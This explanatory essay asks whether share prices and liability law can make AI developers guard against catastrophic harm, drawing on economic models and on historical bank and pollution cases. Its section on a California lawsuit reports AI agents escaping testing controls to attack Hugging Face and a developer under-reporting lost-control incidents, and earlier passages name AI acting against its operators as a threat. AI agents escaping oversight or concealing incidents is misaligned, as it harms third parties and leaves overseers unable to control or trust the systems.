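# Whether capital markets can price and discipline catastrophic AI risk

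## What would it mean for a market to price and discipline catastrophic AI risk?

Companies raise money in capital markets by selling shares and bonds, which investors then trade with one another. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use this money to build systems that have a small chance of doing enormous harm through failure or misuse. A criminal group might use a model to shut down a power grid or design a pathogen, or a system might act against its operators' wishes in ways they can't stop. Most of the victims would own no shares in the company responsible.

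For capital markets to restrain such a company, the risk would have to lower the price of its shares or bonds, and the lower price, or managers' fear of it, would have to change how the company behaves. Economists call this change in behavior market discipline. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' own checks can give companies strong reasons to develop AI responsibly, though they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. Older legal scholarship gives grounds for doubt. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) pointed out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that a hazardous company can be a good investment for its owner even when its net value to society is negative.

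### How a harm reaches a share price

A share entitles its owner to part of whatever the company pays out to shareholders, whether as dividends, in share repurchases or on a sale of the business. In standard theory, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013) explains for general readers, a share is worth the payments that investors expect from it, with distant payments counting for less than near ones. Written out:

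price = the sum, over all future years t, of (expected payment in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly return that investors demand for holding the share. Suppose they expect $5 a year forever and demand 10%. The share price is then $50. If they foresee lawsuits and so expect only $4.50 a year, the price falls to $45. If they still expect $5 but demand 11% because the payments look riskier, it falls to about $45.45.

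That sum has no separate term for harm to other people. Such harm lowers the price only if it reduces what shareholders will receive (through damages, fines, lost customers or stricter regulation) or raises the return they demand. Tomei and colleagues make the same point about their own formula, which values an AI investment as its expected return minus a deduction for uncertainty. The expected return is private, so it leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it. Investors' moral objections also affect the price through r, the return they demand. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) cites earlier research on alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, whose shares earned higher returns, partly, it seems, because institutions bound by social norms held fewer of them.

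A priced risk is one that lowers an asset's price, either by lowering expected payments or by raising the return investors demand. Financial economists often use the phrase more narrowly, as Shen does, for a risk that earns its bearers a higher average return. Whether a risk is priced in this narrower sense depends on whether investors can get rid of it by spreading their money across many assets. A fire at one company's factory is a diversifiable risk because someone who holds shares in five hundred companies is hardly affected and has no reason to demand extra return. The fire still lowers the price of that company's shares, because it lowers the expected payments. A recession is a systematic risk, which hits most assets together, so holding many assets does not remove it.

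AI risks fall on both sides of this line, and some may cross it. Shen expected technical failures of AI systems to affect mostly particular systems and users at the current stage of adoption, but thought they could affect the whole economy once highly capable systems are deeply embedded in production and critical infrastructure. It is hard to predict how much extra return investors would then demand. The textbook model ties the extra return to how closely a share moves with the whole market, but the economist Eugene Fama found that other features, such as a company's size, predicted returns much better.

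### Measuring a reaction

Prices also move for reasons that have little to do with payments. Robert Shiller showed that share prices swing far more than dividends can explain. A high share price is therefore weak evidence that investors have considered a danger and found it small. To learn how investors responded to a particular piece of news, researchers usually use an event study, which measures how far a share price moved after an event, beyond what the general market explains.

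MacKinlay (1997) sets out the procedure in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*. The researcher picks a short window around the event, often the day of the event and the day after. An earlier period, for example the preceding 120 days, is used to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal one. If a share normally moves 1.5% for every 1% move in the market, and it drops 6% after a product recall on a day when the market drops 1%, the abnormal return is −4.5%.

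The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how quick and specific such a reaction can be. Sutter's *The space shuttle and the stock market* recounts how shares in four contractors traded that day, drawing on research by Maloney and Mulherin (2002). Twenty minutes after the news, Martin Marietta was down 3%, Lockheed 5% and Rockwell 6%, and a flood of sell orders had halted trading in Morton Thiokol. By the end of the day, Thiokol was down 12% and the others had regained much of their losses. Investigators later blamed the O-ring, a seal made by Thiokol. An event study of the disaster, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, found a significant abnormal fall across contractors on the day. Any spillover was confined to a narrow group that depended on NASA for more than 5% of revenue.

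Investors on that day were estimating what the accident would cost Thiokol's owners. The deaths of seven astronauts affected the share price only to the extent that they threatened the company's contracts and reputation or exposed it to lawsuits. An event study also detects only reactions to new information. If investors had already priced in a danger, a public warning about it would not move the share price, and the result would look the same as if they had never cared about the danger.

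### Noticing a risk and changing conduct

*Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (Bliss and Flannery, 2001) divides market discipline into monitoring and influence, which writers on the subject often conflate. Monitoring means that investors understand changes in a company's condition and promptly build them into the prices of its securities. Influence means that a price change leads managers to counteract a deterioration in the company's condition.

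They found a lot of earlier evidence that investors monitor banks but much less that investors influence them, so they looked for influence in data from 1986 to 1997 on 107 American companies that own banks. They tested whether movements in a company's share and bond prices preceded changes in managers' actions, such as the dividends they paid, and whether those actions were of a kind that raised the value of the securities. They found that managers' actions often followed price movements, but could not show that the actions helped investors. They concluded that bank supervisors would be unwise to rely on investors to hold down risk.

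The economist Raghuram Rajan, commenting on the paper, argued that if discipline works well, managers anticipate the market's reaction and avoid provoking it, leaving researchers no response to measure. If any test of this sort finds no visible influence, that therefore doesn't show that discipline is absent. Later work did find some influence. *Do stock markets discipline US bank holding companies* (Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues, 2014) reports that bank managers adjusted key strategic variables after the stock market signalled high risk or a poor valuation.

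Investors can press on managers by several routes.

- Cost of capital. A company that wants to raise $10 billion must sell 100 million new shares at $100 each, but 125 million at $80, so a lower price leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the business. This matters most to companies that keep needing outside money.
- Executive pay. Managers who hold shares or options lose when the price falls.
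- Votes. Shareholders can replace directors, and poor performance makes it likelier that managers lose their jobs.
- Takeover. A cheap company attracts buyers who may dismiss its management. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, isolated price falls that came from withdrawals by mutual fund investors and estimated that a drop from the upper to the lower quartile of valuation raised the likelihood of acquisition by seven percentage points, against an average of 6%.
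- Lenders' terms. Creditors can charge more interest, write limits on risk-taking into the loan contract, or refuse to lend again when a debt falls due. Penn Central, an American railway company, had to file for bankruptcy after its short-term lenders refused.

Market influence through these routes may not always make companies more cautious. Bondholders receive no more than their interest and principal however well a company does, so they dislike added risk. Shareholders keep the upside, so they may prefer a riskier plan if its expected return is high enough. Paying managers in shares can therefore encourage them to take more risk, and Bliss and Flannery note that managers with little performance pay may be more cautious than shareholders would like. Hughes, Mester and Moon (2016) found, in data from 2007 and 2013, that market discipline rewarded risk-taking at some of the largest American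 financial institutions. Discipline of that kind would not help prevent a catastrophe.

A bank's investors also have a direct interest in whether it will fail, because they lose money if it does. But even an investor who understood an AI company's finances perfectly might have little reason to study a harm that would fall mainly on strangers.

### Whose loss it is

Economists call such a harm an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it and are not compensated. Helbling's *Externalities* gives the usual example of a factory whose smoke lowers the quality of life of a nearby homeowner. The factory's private costs are smaller than the costs to society, so it produces too much. In principle the two sides could bargain over the smoke, but bargaining requires clear property rights, low transaction costs and shared information. It is hard to see who would do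 the bargaining when most of the population is at risk and nobody agrees on the probability of the accident.

Courts turn part of an externality back into a private cost by making the wrongdoer pay. Limited liability caps that cost for a company's shareholders, who can lose what they invested but owe nothing more for the company's debts or damages. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the example of someone who pays $100 for stock and risks only that $100. The rule has had critics for decades. *Against Limited Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) proposes a federal statute that would make those who control a company liable instead.

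The company itself may also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award because they exceed its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that a party with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. It may then take too little care, and may also take up an activity it should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

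Shavell's ceiling can be combined with the fact that only part of a harm ever becomes a cost to the company:

Shareholders' expected loss = p × min(s × D, A)

Here p is the probability of the disaster in a given year, and D is the total damage it would do. The share of that damage that becomes a legal or commercial cost to the company, including damages, fines and lost sales, is s. It is lower when victims cannot prove which company's model caused their injury, or when a law grants immunity. A is the value shareholders can lose, roughly the market value of their shares, and "min" means the smaller of s × D and A.

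Society's expected loss is p × D, and owners have no financial reason to count the part of it that exceeds their own expected loss. Once s × D passes A, a disaster twice as large costs shareholders nothing extra. They still have an incentive to prevent the disaster because they gain from a lower p, but they gain nothing from precautions that would cut the damage from ten times A to five times A. Companies can also deliberately shrink A. Hansmann and Kraakman cite evidence that tobacco and hazardous-waste businesses placed dangerous operations in separate subsidiaries to shield the rest of the group's assets.

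### Four sizes of harm

How much of an AI disaster reaches shareholders depends on its size relative to the company and to the economy.

| Size of harm | Example | What the company's shareholders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Losses the company can pay | A faulty model costs business customers money and the company settles their claims | s × D, which is less than A |
| Losses above its assets | Criminals use the model in a cyberattack that creates liabilities several times the company's value | A; the victims bear the rest |
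| Survivable economy-wide catastrophe | An engineered epidemic does vast damage but leaves people, courts and markets functioning | At most A on this company, plus losses on their other investments |
| Extinction | Everyone dies, investors included | Everything, with nobody left to pay, sue or trade |

The largest loss a company can pay depends on its assets. A claim that a giant technology group could pay from a year's profits might bankrupt a smaller developer of the same model.

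A diversified owner, such as an index fund that holds shares in most listed companies, bears part of the harm that one company does to the others. An economy-wide catastrophe can therefore cost it much more than an ordinary bankruptcy. If a single developer goes bankrupt because of its liabilities, the fund loses a small part of its portfolio. If that developer's model sets off an epidemic, the fund also loses money on its shares in airlines, banks and shops, and those losses can be many times larger than its stake in the developer. The formula leaves them out because it counts only what shareholders lose on the company that caused the damage. It still gives p × A for extinction, although no investor could profit from having foreseen it.

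## How much of an AI catastrophe would shareholders pay for?

Shareholders' expected loss from a disaster depends on its probability, the share of the damage that becomes a cost to the company (s), and the most that shareholders can lose (A). In a large AI disaster, other people would bear much of the damage, both because the company would pay for only part of it and because shareholders can lose no more than A.

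Companies describe their risks to investors in the same terms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus in 2026 to sell shares to the public. About 30% of the document concerns risk, according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. The prospectus describes catastrophes, rogue agents and lost jobs as possible costs to Anthropic, and does not count the harm its products could do to everyone else. The omission is not a flaw, since a prospectus exists to warn investors about their own losses, but it means that an investor who read the whole document would learn about s × D and very little about D.

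### Harm that never becomes a bill

A victim who sues must normally prove that the defendant caused the injury, and the usual standard in American civil cases is "more likely than not". Suppose a criminal group had a 10% chance of releasing a pathogen without help, and a model's advice raised that chance to 15%. If the attack succeeds, there is a one in three chance that the advice made the difference. Every victim would fail to meet the standard, and the developer might pay nothing although its model accounted for a third of the expected deaths. If the advice had raised the chance of an attack to 25%, the probability that it made the difference would be three in five, and the developer might owe damages to every victim. A modest change in the evidence can therefore move s from zero to nearly one.

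The European Union is about to make such claims easier to prove. Its revised product liability directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even if it was careful. Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if technical complexity makes that excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once the victim shows that it is likely. The victim does not have to explain the AI system's inner workings. The company can try to rebut the presumption. If it fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court will presume that its product was defective.

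The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. Each member state has to pass its own law to implement the directive, and progress varies. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Germany's parliament followed in October 2026. In Austria, the government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) found in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

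Even with easier proof, the developer is only one of several parties who contribute to an accident. Another company may have built a product on the model, a customer may have set it up badly, and a criminal may have misused it. American courts often don't hold a defendant responsible for harm caused by a stranger's deliberate crime unless the defendant could have foreseen it. AI companies have warned about misuse for years, which makes foresight easier to prove. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti points out. If warnings raise s, a company has a financial reason to give fewer of them.

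Under the directive, a third party's act does not reduce the liability of a company whose product was defective. Where several companies are liable, a victim can claim the whole amount from any of them, so the richest company in the chain could pay more than its own share. But the victim must first prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A model that gives a criminal instructions already available in a library may not meet that definition. The directive also excludes information as such from its definition of a product, and developers may argue that a recipe for a pathogen is information. They have another defence if they can prove that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers will probably try this defence often, since researchers cannot fully explain why AI models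 behave as they do.

A business may lose money because a disaster has closed its suppliers, even though its own property is undamaged. American courts generally do not compensate this kind of loss, which lawyers call pure economic loss. The directive does not compensate it either, although it leaves other national laws in place. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, destroyed data and damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. After an attack on a power grid, a patient injured when a ventilator stopped might have a claim, but a factory that lost a month's production would not. In a disaster that disrupts the whole economy, much of the damage could be pure economic loss.

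Time limits rule out more claims. The right to compensation under the directive normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or twenty-five years if an injury is slow to emerge. Someone born thirty years after a model's release could not use these rules to sue over lasting contamination it had caused. People who are never born because a disaster killed their would-be parents cannot sue under any rules, and in an extinction they may account for most of the loss.

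The directive has another gap that matters particularly for AI. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service (first used it commercially in the EU). An experimental model that escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a European hospital might therefore fall outside the rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

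These exclusions compound. Suppose an attack on a power grid does $100 billion of damage, $70 billion of it pure economic loss, and victims have a 40% chance of proving their case against the developer for the remaining $30 billion. The developer's expected liability is $12 billion, so s is 0.12.

Fines and lost customers would add something to that. Customers are quick to leave a supplier whose product harms them, but they have less reason to leave if it harms a stranger. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) similarly argues that market forces support liability when a product injures its buyers but provide too little discipline for catastrophic accidents that hit outsiders.

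### California v. OpenAI

Hardly any of these obstacles arose in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No criminal used the models to cause the harm, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models did it. California's attorney general sued on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack in which hundreds of agents running on experimental models took part over about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. To show that the attack was foreseeable, the complaint cites warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks that OpenAI itself had made over nearly a decade.

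OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A spokesperson quoted in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

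The state relies on a law against unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. It wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It is not asking for damages in proportion to the harm.

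The size of that penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If the court found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. Neither figure depends directly on how much damage the agents did. The agents reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, but the rate per violation would be the same if they had disabled a hospital network.

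A court order could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties. If a judge stopped it from testing its most capable models until it had a secure place to do so, it might lose months to its competitors. Investors could price in that risk before any catastrophe, and a company could avoid such an order by securing its tests beforehand. This is the most promising way for liability law to affect share prices, because it applies while the company is still solvent and the harm is small. It depends on officials noticing near misses and being willing to sue over them.

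Boone reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mainly over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults. Florida's suit is closer to an ordinary claim for compensation. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), it pleads negligence and strict liability, which applies even without carelessness, and seeks damages as well as penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. That would put a decision-maker's own money at risk as well as the company's, although one person's fortune would add little to the compensation for a catastrophe.

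### When the damages exceed the company's assets

Even if courts charged a developer for all the harm it caused, Shavell's judgment-proof problem would remain. The effect on its precautions can be written out. Let x be what a company spends on precautions each year, and let p(x) be the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The best level of x for society is the one that minimizes the cost of precautions plus the expected damage:

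x + p(x) × D

A company that can lose no more than A, where A is less than D, will minimize a different sum:

x + p(x) × A

Society gains from further precautions until another dollar spent prevents only a dollar of expected damage, but the company stops when another dollar prevents only a dollar of its own expected loss. If D is twenty times A, another dollar at that point would still prevent about $20 of expected damage to society.

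*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) applies the argument to leading AI developers. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. Friedman doubts that any AI company could pay for damage on the scale of the pandemic.

Unlimited liability alone does not solve the problem, because a bankrupt company cannot pay what it owes. The EU directive forbids member states to cap a company's liability and allows them to set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims of insolvent companies. These schemes help victims but do not increase shareholders' losses. Punitive damages and compulsory insurance are meant to make companies bear more of the risk before a disaster happens.

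### A worked example

Suppose a developer's shares are worth $1 trillion (A). Each year there is a 0.1% chance (p = 0.001) that its model will cause a disaster that does $20 trillion of damage (D), half of which (s = 0.5) would become a cost to the company.

If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cause $20 trillion in losses, society's expected loss is $20 billion a year. The company would owe $10 trillion, but its shareholders can lose only $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $1 billion a year, or 5% of society's. If investors demand a 10% return and expect steady payments, a 0.1% yearly chance of losing everything would lower the share price by only about 1%. Even if investors priced their own risk correctly, the effect would be hard to see among ordinary price movements.

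Now suppose the company can choose between two precautions, each of which costs $5 billion a year. Better security would halve the probability of the disaster, saving society $10 billion a year and shareholders $0.5 billion. A system for detecting and shutting down a runaway model would leave the probability unchanged but cut the damage to $4 trillion. This would save society $16 billion a year but save shareholders nothing, because half of $4 trillion is still more than the company is worth.

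Both precautions are good value for society, but a company that cared only about its shareholders would buy neither. If it could have one for free, it would choose the security measure, even though the shutdown system does more good. Limited assets therefore distort both the kind and the amount of safety work a company prefers.

Shareholders would need to have at least $10 trillion to lose in the company for the security measure to pay for itself. Even then, they would only break even on a measure whose value to society is twice its cost, because s removes half the benefit. The shutdown system would start to pay for itself at $7 trillion.

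The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which the company pays however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that took the care a court requires would owe nothing. If that standard demanded the security measure, and all the shareholders' losses came from court awards, adopting it would remove their whole expected loss of $1 billion, not just half. The measure would pay for itself in a company worth $5 trillion. Shavell found that negligence has this advantage more generally, since it can induce proper care from a company whose assets fall somewhat short of the harm. A negligence rule works only if courts can tell which precautions the company should have taken, which is hard with a technology this new.

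The $1 billion figure may be too high, because it assumes that the company always has to pay half the damage. Often, victims either prove their case and recover everything or fail and get nothing. If the company has a 50% chance of owing the full $20 trillion and a 50% chance of owing nothing, s still averages 0.5, but shareholders lose their $1 trillion only half the time. Their expected loss falls to $0.5 billion a year, because owing $20 trillion instead of $10 trillion can't cost them more than the $1 trillion they have.

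### Shares as options

Capped losses can also make a dangerous plan attractive. Financial economists explain this by comparing a share to a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a fixed price. If the thing turns out to be worth less than that price, the holder walks away and loses only what the option cost. Robert Merton used the comparison in 1974 to work out the value of corporate debt. Shareholders in an indebted company can keep its assets by paying off the debts, or walk away and leave the assets to the lenders. If V is the value of the assets and F the amount owed, then when the debt falls due:

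value of the shares = max(V − F, 0)

Suppose a company has assets of $100 billion and owes $90 billion, which leaves $10 billion for shareholders. Its managers could bet on a project that is equally likely to leave the assets worth $150 billion or $50 billion. The average is still $100 billion, but shareholders would receive $60 billion if the project succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of $30 billion. Their extra $20 billion comes from the lenders, who would receive $90 billion or $50 billion, an average of $70 billion. The greater variance, or spread of possible results, makes the shares more valuable without raising the average value of the assets.

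In an AI disaster, victims take the place of the lenders, and F is the damages that a court awards. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and no debts, and courts would charge it for all the damage it causes. If it tests a new model for six more months, it will certainly earn $5 billion. If it launches now, it has a 95% chance of earning $15 billion and a 5% chance of an accident that does $400 billion of damage and earns it nothing. Counting everyone's gains and losses, launching now loses $5.75 billion on average. But shareholders would rather launch, because their company would be worth $109.25 billion on average, compared with $105 billion if they wait.

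Lenders can protect themselves through the terms of their loans, but the people who would suffer in an AI disaster have no contract with the developer and usually don't know they are bearing its risk. They receive no extra compensation when the developer adopts a more dangerous plan.

Capped losses make shares resemble an option, but they lead shareholders to prefer more risk mainly when a disaster could use up everything the company has. A company worth $1 trillion with few debts can have a bad year, lose a lawsuit or recall a product without coming near bankruptcy, so its shareholders bear those losses as fully as they enjoy gains. But shareholders of a developer that is already running out of money have little left to lose from any gamble.

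### The deterrent of losing a large company

Losing a trillion-dollar company would be terrible for its owners, so they would want to avoid a catastrophe even if they did not face the full $20 trillion. Managers and founders often have much of their wealth in the company, along with their careers and reputations, so they may fear its destruction more than an investor with a small stake. A disaster could also ruin shareholders without a successful lawsuit, because the shares could become worthless if governments banned the company's models or customers left. When A measures what shareholders could lose, it is larger than the sum that victims could collect, because much of a developer's market value consists of expected profits that would vanish before a court could seize them.

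Large parent companies have even more to lose. Alphabet, for example, earns most of its money from Google's advertising, and damages that would bankrupt a stand-alone developer might cost it a few years of profits. The table applies the formula to three companies of different value, using Friedman's two historical disasters and a $2 trillion disaster in between. It assumes that half of the damage becomes a cost to the company. The percentages show how much of the total damage shareholders would bear.

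| Damage | Company worth $50 billion | Company worth $1 trillion | Company worth $4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | $50 billion (40%) | $62.5 billion (50%) | $62.5 billion (50%) |
| $2 trillion | $50 billion (2.5%) | $1 trillion (50%) | $1 trillion (50%) |
| $16 trillion (coronavirus pandemic, United States) | $50 billion (0.3%) | $1 trillion (6%) | $4 trillion (25%) |

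The objection succeeds for damage up to A ÷ s. With s = 0.5, that threshold is $2 trillion for the company worth $1 trillion and $8 trillion for the one worth $4 trillion. Within that range, shareholders gain from any reduction in the damage or its probability. If the trillion-dollar company faced a 1% yearly chance of a disaster like Katrina, halving that chance would save its shareholders about $312 million a year, enough to justify spending $300 million. They would still turn down some worthwhile precautions, because they bear only half of the harm. A lower s raises the threshold but weakens the incentive at every point below it.

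The objection is only partly right above the threshold, which includes extinction, because the shareholders' loss no longer grows with the damage. In the worked example, a parent worth $4 trillion would gain $2 billion a year from either precaution. That is much more than $0.5 billion for one and nothing for the other, but less than the $5 billion each would cost.

A parent company is a shareholder in its subsidiaries, so limited liability normally protects its other assets from claims by a subsidiary's victims. But Alphabet develops its Gemini models within Google, the subsidiary that also runs its search business, so victims could probably collect from the advertising profits. Microsoft is a part-owner of OpenAI and could lose the value of its stake, but the stake alone would not make it liable for damages OpenAI owes.

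A government bailout could also reduce shareholders' losses. Trout lists the prospect of a bailout among the things that cap a company's losses and so weaken its reasons for care. An AI developer whose models ran much of the economy would be a strong candidate for one. Friedman suggests that society might do better to keep a developer in business after a catastrophe if, for example, it were close to a major safety breakthrough. A bailout would weaken the deterrent only if it left existing shareholders with valuable shares.

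The arithmetic assumes that owners respond to how much they themselves could lose. Past changes in shareholders' liability make it possible to test that assumption.

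## Do owners take less risk when more of the loss is theirs?

From 1864 until the 1930s, shareholders of American national banks, those with a federal charter, had double liability. If a bank failed and could not repay its depositors, each shareholder could lose their investment and also owe up to the par value of their shares, the face value set when the bank issued them. Someone who had paid $100 for a share with a par value of $100 could lose $200. Senator Sherman, one of the architects of the national banking system, said the rule would keep shareholders and directors from "engaging in hazardous operations" (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021, *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*).

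States set their own liability rules for the banks they chartered. By 1929, 38 states had double liability or something stricter (Mitchener and Richardson, *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, 2013). California did not cap what shareholders owed, while a minority of states, including Missouri and New Jersey, kept ordinary limited liability. Economists can therefore compare similar banks whose owners stood to lose different amounts.

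### Banks under double liability

*The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty 1998) compares banks in California, Illinois and Missouri from 1900 to 1915. Banks under stricter liability rules had less volatile share returns and a smaller proportion of risky assets. They were also less likely to add risky assets when their net worth fell. The comparison of shares to options predicts this, because owners who would still owe money if the bank failed have more reason to avoid gambling when it is in trouble. *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* reports a similar association between heavier liability and lower risk from 1878 to 1912.

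Mitchener and Richardson followed American states from 1910 to 1955, as their laws on bank shareholders' liability changed at different times. Where shareholders had extra liability, banks borrowed and lent less per dollar of capital, so they could survive larger losses. Repeal of these laws is a less clean test than adoption because at least 15 states dropped double liability only for banks that joined the new federal deposit insurance scheme. Insured depositors have less reason to worry about a bank's risks.

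Aldunate and colleagues made the most careful comparison, using about 4,200 state-chartered banks during the Great Depression. They paired six states that had ordinary limited liability with six neighbors that had double liability. The states in each pair were in the same Federal Reserve district and had similar failure rates among national banks, which faced double liability everywhere. The researchers compared banks of similar size and counted a bank as distressed if it closed, suspended business temporarily, sold itself to another bank or issued shares to replace lost capital. Under limited liability, distress was 29% more common, permanent closures were 20% more common and acquisitions were 69% more common.

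Shareholders paid the extra sum only after a bank had failed, so the money could not have kept any bank open. The difference must have come from how people behaved beforehand, though it is not clear whose behavior mattered most. In 1928 the limited-liability banks did not have more debt or less cash than the others. They may have made riskier loans or gambled after their first losses. Depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw money from banks they believed, rightly or wrongly, to be riskier.

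In a summary of the research, Aldunate (2021) conjectures that double liability worked mainly through directors and managers, who usually owned large stakes. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a study of New England bankers between 1867 and 1880, supports this. Some states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married afterwards, so bankers who married after the law had less family wealth at risk than those who married before it. Banks whose managers had this protection borrowed more than the others, were slower to recognize losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which makes it less likely that some other difference between the groups explains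 them.

Today, the people who own a large company's shares often don't run it. A saver whose index fund holds a thousandth of a percent of an AI developer has no say in when it releases a model. Charging that saver for a disaster would change the developer's conduct only if millions of such savers, or the funds acting for them, pressed its managers. A founder with a large stake is more like the bankers of the 1920s.

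### Liability in a general crisis

Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concluded that double liability reduced risk but did not guarantee stability when many banks were in trouble at once. According to Aldunate and colleagues, Grossman's data on American states from 1892 to 1930 show that states with ordinary limited liability had more bank failures than those with double liability in normal years, but fewer during banking crises, especially in 1930.

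The 29% figure from the Great Depression supports the opposite conclusion, and it comes from matching individual banks with their neighbors rather than from state totals. But another close comparison of the same period found no drop in risk. *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) compares state banks in New York, which had double liability, with those in New Jersey, which did not. It includes only Federal Reserve members and uses the national banks in each state to adjust for differences between the local economies. From 1925 to 1929, banks under double liability held no more cash or capital relative to their assets than the others. Once the Depression began, deposits in limited-liability banks fell by an extra 2.75 percentage points every six months.

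Anderson and colleagues attribute the result to depositors. If shareholders will cover part of the losses, depositors have less reason to watch a bank and threaten to withdraw their money, which works against the restraint that liability places on shareholders. This offset should be smaller for an AI disaster. Most of its potential victims have no money in the company to withdraw, so extra protection for them would not remove any influence they now have.

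Shareholders may be unable to pay after a general disaster. Mitchener and Richardson report that federal authorities collected $68.4 million under double liability between 1865 and 1934, or 28.3% of what creditors of failed national banks had lost. Hendrickson (2014), in *Contingent Liability, Capital Requirements, and Financial Reform*, argues for a return to such liability and puts collections over the same period at a little more than half of the sums demanded. Mitchener and Richardson find that this share never exceeded 49.8% during the Depression, because many shareholders were already in serious financial trouble.

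Congress removed double liability from newly issued national bank shares in 1933, and two years later it allowed national banks to end it on all their shares. Many shareholders had bought during the 1920s boom or inherited their shares, and resented bills for decisions they had no part in. Policymakers also wanted investors to put new money into weak banks, and double liability discouraged that.

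An AI catastrophe that damaged the whole economy would create the same difficulties. Shareholders would owe damages just as their jobs were at risk and their homes and other investments were losing value, and governments would be under pressure to cancel the debt. If investors expect governments to cancel it, making shareholders liable will have less effect on the share price and on the company's precautions.

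### Polluters after *Bestfoods*

Industrial pollution is closer to the AI case than banking is, because many of its victims had no dealings with the polluter, whereas banks mostly harm people who chose to lend to them. Under the 1980 US Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency can make companies pay to clean up toxic sites, which costs an average of $43 million per site. The agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, but the company filed for bankruptcy and the agency recovered only a fraction of that.

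Courts disagreed about whether a parent company was liable when its subsidiary could not pay for its pollution. Some regional courts held the parent liable if it had been able to control the subsidiary. Others required that the parent had itself operated the polluting plant. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court applied the narrower test everywhere. Parents in regions that had used the broader test suddenly had more protection, while parents elsewhere had about as much as before.

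Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this change to measure how protection from liability affects pollution. They studied plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies, comparing those in the affected regions with plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose 5–9% at the affected plants relative to the others.

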